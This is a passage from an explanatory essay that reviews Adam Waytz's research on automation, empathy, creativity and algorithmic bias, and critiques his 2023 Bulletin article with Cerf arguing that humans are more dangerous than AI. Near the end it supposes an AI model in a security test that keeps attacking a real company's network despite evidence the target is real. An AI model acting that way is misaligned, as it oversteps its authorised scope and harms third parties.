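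But he warns that concentrating on these skills can lead to burnout. His solution is leisure, which he describes as another thing robots can't do. In the IndustryWeek interview he urges companies to let employees "disengage", and the article suggests more vacation and fewer after-hours emails instead of office foosball tables. Leisure is an odd competitive advantage over machines, since they don't tire and so don't need it. His argument that people work better after letting their minds wander is more convincing. A getAbstract reviewer liked *Leisure Is Our Killer App* but called its supporting research "a bit thin".

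Waytz also said in 2019 that robots "have not caught up with us yet" on social intelligence and empathy. They now have, at least in writing. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht had 556 people compare replies to descriptions of personal experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of human writers, including trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. They were judging short texts about other people's experiences, which is very different from having a friendship or a course of therapy.

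But people care who is offering the empathy. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received AI-written replies to their own emotional situations. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when the researchers attributed them to a human.

This resembles what marketing researchers call the handmade effect, which Waytz's coffee mug illustrates. In both cases, people respond to the belief that a person was involved. That gives human work an advantage that better machines can't remove, but only if customers know about the person and care enough to pay. In an article republished by WordDisk, researchers found that many consumers seem unwilling to pay more for human creative work, whatever they believe about its value.

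### Betting on creativity

In his latest research on the subject, Waytz studies which skills workers themselves rely on when they believe technology endangers their careers. *Poets Over Quants* (2025), by Gamez-Djokic, Waytz and Kouchaki, reports nine studies of this belief, called automation threat, with 2,320 participants.

In a typical experiment, 441 people imagined applying for a job and chose three skills to highlight. Those who had first read about competition from automation chose an average of 1.35 creative skills and 1.01 technical ones. Those who had read nothing about the labor market chose an average of 0.81 creative skills and 1.31 technical ones. Reading about competition from foreign workers didn't produce a similar shift toward creative skills.

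The pattern also appeared in choices about training and employers. Science and engineering students who read about automation preferred courses on creativity to technical courses. Among working adults, 73 percent of those who read about automation chose a company with a creative culture over an analytical one, compared with 58 percent of those who read about foreign workers. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance?* (2026), Waytz says of work that feels distinctively human, "A company that values creativity signals that experience."

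By contrast, participants didn't expect automation to make social skills more valuable, although they thought machines were unlikely to replace those skills. This finding fits poorly with Waytz's 2019 advice, which treats sociability as one of people's main strengths. It also differs from the results of the botsourcing experiments, in which people were especially reluctant to give robots jobs that require feeling. Perhaps people want humans to do that work but don't expect employers to reward it.

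The last two experiments took place in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Participants still favored creative skills when the researchers told them that AI was good at creative work. But people who read about foreign workers now favored creative skills too, although less strongly, so the preference was no longer specific to automation.

These studies measure what people believe about creativity, not AI's actual abilities. "We're not claiming that creativity is objectively automation-proof," Gamez-Djokic told Kellogg Insight. She also told Dolan (2025), in *Fears about AI push workers to embrace creativity over coding*, that the studies were mostly American and did not track whether emphasizing creativity helps anyone get a job.

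Tests of AI itself give less reason for confidence. In *Has the Creativity of Large Language Models Peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta gave 14 models two standard creativity tests. When asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, every model scored higher on average than the average person. Only 0.28 percent of the models' answers reached the level of the top tenth of human answers. But those models are now well behind the best available, and short tests are weak evidence of how well AI can design a product or write a novel.

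Labor market evidence has so far been more favorable to the participants' bet. Research described by Newcastle University suggests that employers increasingly want AI skills and creativity together. In the United States, Gallup found that artists in occupations more exposed to AI earned modestly more in 2023, though the gain faded somewhat in 2024. It also found that their total working hours rose from 2022 and stayed high through 2024.

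## His argument that people are a greater danger than AI

In August 2023, Moran Cerf and Waytz published *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*. They argue that people already do most of the damage that the public fears from AI. The four-page article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about nuclear war and other threats to humanity. Cerf, a neuroscientist and business professor at Columbia University who used to work in cybersecurity, studies how AI could help leaders make decisions about nuclear weapons.

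According to the note on contributors, Waytz "has consulted with Google on its chatbot, Bard". Yet the disclosure statement lists no potential conflict of interest. Google stands to gain if people fear AI less, so the consulting belonged in that statement.

Three weeks earlier, Waytz discussed a similar idea on The Feedback Loop. According to the episode notes, demonizing technology often "blinds us to the real source of our societal struggles", which is the people using it. The 54-minute interview also covered religion, echo chambers and the difference between meeting online and in person. His reasons appear in the article but not in the episode notes.

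### An answer to two open letters

Cerf and Waytz were responding to two public warnings from earlier that year. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, had called for a pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety had compared the danger of AI to that of nuclear war. Cerf and Waytz say the Center's statement suggests "drastic measures", but it is a single sentence that only asks the world to make the risk of extinction from AI a priority, without proposing any measures.

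They mention the cynical view that such warnings are good publicity for AI companies, but their own objection is that the warnings are a "red herring". They think the fears about misinformation, unemployment and machines outpacing human intelligence are well founded, and they accept that AI "can become a modern-day imminent danger". But they argue that, for now, human decision-making is a far bigger threat and AI is the best tool for reducing it.

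Cerf and Waytz's complaint is partly about attention. They cite research suggesting that when people focus more on one threat, they focus less on others. In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) make a similar argument about Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, which they fear draws worry away from climate change. Limited attention is a good reason to set priorities, but it doesn't determine which danger should come first.

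Cerf and Waytz also object that people tend to judge AI by whether it is perfect at a task such as driving, when they should ask whether it is "better than humans". This is sensible, since a self-driving car that sometimes crashes can still save lives if it replaces a driver who crashes more often.

### Does the evidence meet their own standard?

Finding out whether AI is better than people requires comparing the two on the same task. Some of the research in the article does this, including a study that found an algorithm could make less racially biased bail decisions than human judges, with better results for public safety. But much of the other evidence only shows who has done the most harm so far.

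On misinformation, Cerf and Waytz cite a study of 126,000 news stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. False news spread more than true news because people, not bots, were more likely to spread it. That explains the difference, but not how much of the total spread came from bots. The data also end years before chatbots could write a convincing news story.

On nuclear war, Cerf and Waytz report that people in war games showed an "alarming tendency" to launch catastrophic attacks, while AI made better decisions in "nearly all scenarios". This could be the most important comparison in the article, because it concerns a threat of extinction. But they don't describe the AI or give any error rates, and their reference for the war games is a Financial Times article. They also say that in most cases people came to agree with the AI's choice after thinking longer. So people could often reach the same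 choice on their own, although a leader in a nuclear crisis may not have the time.

On hacking, they argue that most famous leaks needed no AI. Jack Teixeira, the national guardsman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, already had top secret clearance. They also cite an IBM finding that human error, such as falling for a phishing email, caused 95 percent of security breaches. But a breach counts as human error whenever a person falls for the email, even if an AI wrote it.

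They argue that people are responsible when AI replaces workers. AI may be able to do a customer service representative's work, but people decide whether to replace the representative. "Blaming technology lets people off the hook," they write. That is fair, but if whoever decided to use AI is to blame for everything it does, people will always count as the greater danger.

### The road figures

Cerf and Waytz write that there are more than six million road accidents a year, "with 42,939 fatal incidents", and that 98 percent are due to human error. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2021* (2023) gives 42,939 as the number of people who died in the United States in 2021, in 39,508 crashes. The article overstates the number of fatal crashes by about 9 percent, which makes little difference to the argument.

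The 98 percent figure is a bigger problem. Cerf and Waytz credit it to a poster by the General Services Administration (GSA), a US agency that manages federal vehicles, but the agency's other materials give lower figures. A companion poster, *Distracted Driving*, attributes 80 percent of crashes to driver inattention, a narrower category. A GSA article (2016) puts human error at 90 percent, citing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

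NHTSA's own best-known figure is 94 percent, from a 2015 memo based on a sample of 5,470 crashes. It is the share of crashes in which researchers assigned the "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events, to the driver. The memo includes a warning not to read this as the cause of the crash. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, criticized NHTSA for presenting it that way, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, and NHTSA promised to change the wording. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Homendy said her investigators also look at the vehicle, the road and the regulators. Cerf and Waytz published their higher figure the following year.

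Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that machines drive better, because people drive nearly all cars and so make nearly all the driving errors. Cerf and Waytz base their claim about the benefit of self-driving cars on an estimated 76 percent reduction, which they credit to a Boston Consulting Group report on the European market for car parts and repairs.

Another reference seems to contradict the claim it is meant to support. To show that AI has corrected wrongful convictions, they cite a Vice article in which Detroit's police chief says facial recognition software misidentifies people 96 percent of the time.

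### Should people be in charge of fairness?

In 2019, Waytz wanted people to apply moral rules, and used Amazon's delivery map to show why. In 2023, he and Cerf wrote that keeping humans "at the helm" of hiring and lending was "at best, questionable".

Their reason is that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people, as the economist Sendhil Mullainathan puts it. Mullainathan and his colleagues studied a UnitedHealth algorithm that scored patients' health risks, using the cost of their care as a measure of illness. Society spends less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. Once the researchers found the problem, they could easily change the measure and produce relatively unbiased scores. Changing the judgment of thousands of doctors would be much harder.

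But some biased algorithms are hard to fix. Cerf and Waytz also mention an Amazon recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and rated women lower. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned the tool. The company's engineers had corrected the specific faults they found, but couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in some other way.

The 2019 and 2023 positions are compatible if algorithms decide individual cases while people set the rules and check the results. Waytz himself told Kellogg Insight in 2019 that "you still need a human working on that algorithm" to ask whether it discriminates, which fits this arrangement. In the UnitedHealth case, too, people noticed the bias and decided what a fair score should measure. The host's broader version, "Let the humans handle the moral stuff", is harder to defend after the 2023 article.

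On the podcast, the case for human control rested partly on research showing that people prefer humans to make moral decisions. Four years later, Cerf and Waytz treated a similar preference as a problem, citing research in which managers rejected biased algorithms in favor of people who were even more biased. In the article, Waytz doesn't explain the change.

### Who gets the blame

Cerf and Waytz think AI's harms get too much attention compared with people's. Some of Waytz's own research suggests that people may react too mildly to AI, at least when it discriminates. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues ran eight studies on gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. Even tech workers in Norway who said they knew more about AI reacted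 this way.

The likely reason is that people don't think a machine has any motive to be prejudiced, according to a manuscript of the same study, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*. Participants were angrier when they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had created the algorithm, because they could then blame people who had a motive.

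Bigman and colleagues also found that participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable if its algorithm had discriminated. This supports the warning about excusing people, since a company could escape blame by leaving a biased decision to software. In the 2014 driving study, giving a self-driving car a name and voice also reduced blame after a crash. But the Bigman finding also means that harm done through AI can provoke too little anger. Cerf and Waytz don't cite the Bigman study.

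The explanation about motives is also uncertain. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies in which 1,252 participants considered an algorithm more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing.

### When automation changes how people treat each other

People sometimes respond to a threat from machines with hostility toward other people. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz (2020) examined this in *Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration*, which reports 12 studies with 31,581 participants. In surveys from the United States and Europe between 1986 and 2017, people who worried more about automation had more negative attitudes toward immigrants. The researchers linked this to two kinds of perceived threat, "realistic" threats to things such as jobs and "symbolic" threats to a group's values.

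The strongest evidence that worry about automation causes hostility is an experiment, since surveys alone can't show causation. Participants had to choose whom to lay off, and they chose a greater share of immigrants when the reason was automation than when it was restructuring, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*.

Other experiments found no such effect on opinions. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, tested whether people would blame immigrants less after learning about the jobs that automation could destroy. Across three studies, participants' views on immigration and trade didn't change, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). The two results are compatible if automation affects whom people would lay off more than it affects their general opinions.

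A week before the Bulletin article, Waytz and four co-authors published *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023). They argue that people often turn to religion for practical help, such as curing an illness, and need it less when machines seem able to do almost anything.

The researchers compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion important in their daily lives fell by about 3 percent per decade, while it barely changed in countries with few robots. The pattern remained after they accounted for wealth and other technology, and they found a similar one across 110 American metropolitan areas.

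They also followed individuals, using a survey of 69,021 people in New Zealand between 2009 and 2020. The odds of believing in God were 45 percent lower for people whose jobs had well above average exposure to AI. But the researchers measured exposure by how important programming was to the job, and few programmers worked with AI in 2009. When they looked at changes within the same person over time, the effect was much smaller, though still significant.

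In an experiment with 1,400 people, those who read about advances in AI reported less religious conviction than those who read about other science. The experiment measured an immediate reaction to a few paragraphs, which may not last.

Religious decline isn't necessarily a harm, and these studies don't assign blame. But they treat automation itself as a cause of social change, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are the real source of society's problems.

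### Past harm and future systems

The main objection to the Bulletin article is that past harm by people is weak evidence of what future AI might do. People have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 and no AI has, so only people could have come close to using them. The open letters were about systems that didn't exist yet, and a record of harm up to 2023 can't show that those systems will be safe.

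Cerf and Waytz would probably reply that they never claimed otherwise. They limit their argument to "at this point" and say that AI could become an imminent danger. They could add that nuclear war and climate change are threats now, and that not using AI to address them has a downside too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks they dismissed the risk. But it doesn't answer the letters, which called for action before the danger arrived, and it means the article's conclusion has to change as AI changes.

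Later evidence supports them best on driving. In 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had in the same cities, which is the kind of comparison their own standard calls for. But in March 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's system for partly automated driving. The drivers trusted the system too much, so blaming only the driver or only the machine would miss the problem. The agency also noted that no federal rule requires such systems to record data in a crash, which makes it harder to tell whether they are safer than people.

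The article is out of date on hacking. In 2023, Cerf and Waytz wrote that the only concerning attacks by AI were ones that imitated human communication to trick people. Attackers now also use AI to help write malicious code, so AI helps them as well as defenders. People are still behind these attacks, so Cerf and Waytz could still count the harm as human.

The idea that people are always the ones pressing the buttons is also harder to defend when AI systems act with little supervision. Suppose a company tells an AI model to attack a simulated network as a security test, but a configuration mistake leaves the model connected to the internet, and it breaks into a real company's computers. A person made the configuration mistake, but if the model had evidence that the target was real and carried on anyway, that mistake is only part of the explanation, because nobody intended the model to attack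 one.

Searches found no later public statement by Waytz on whether people or AI are more dangerous. In early December 2026, Kellogg Insight's list of his work included nothing on the subject.
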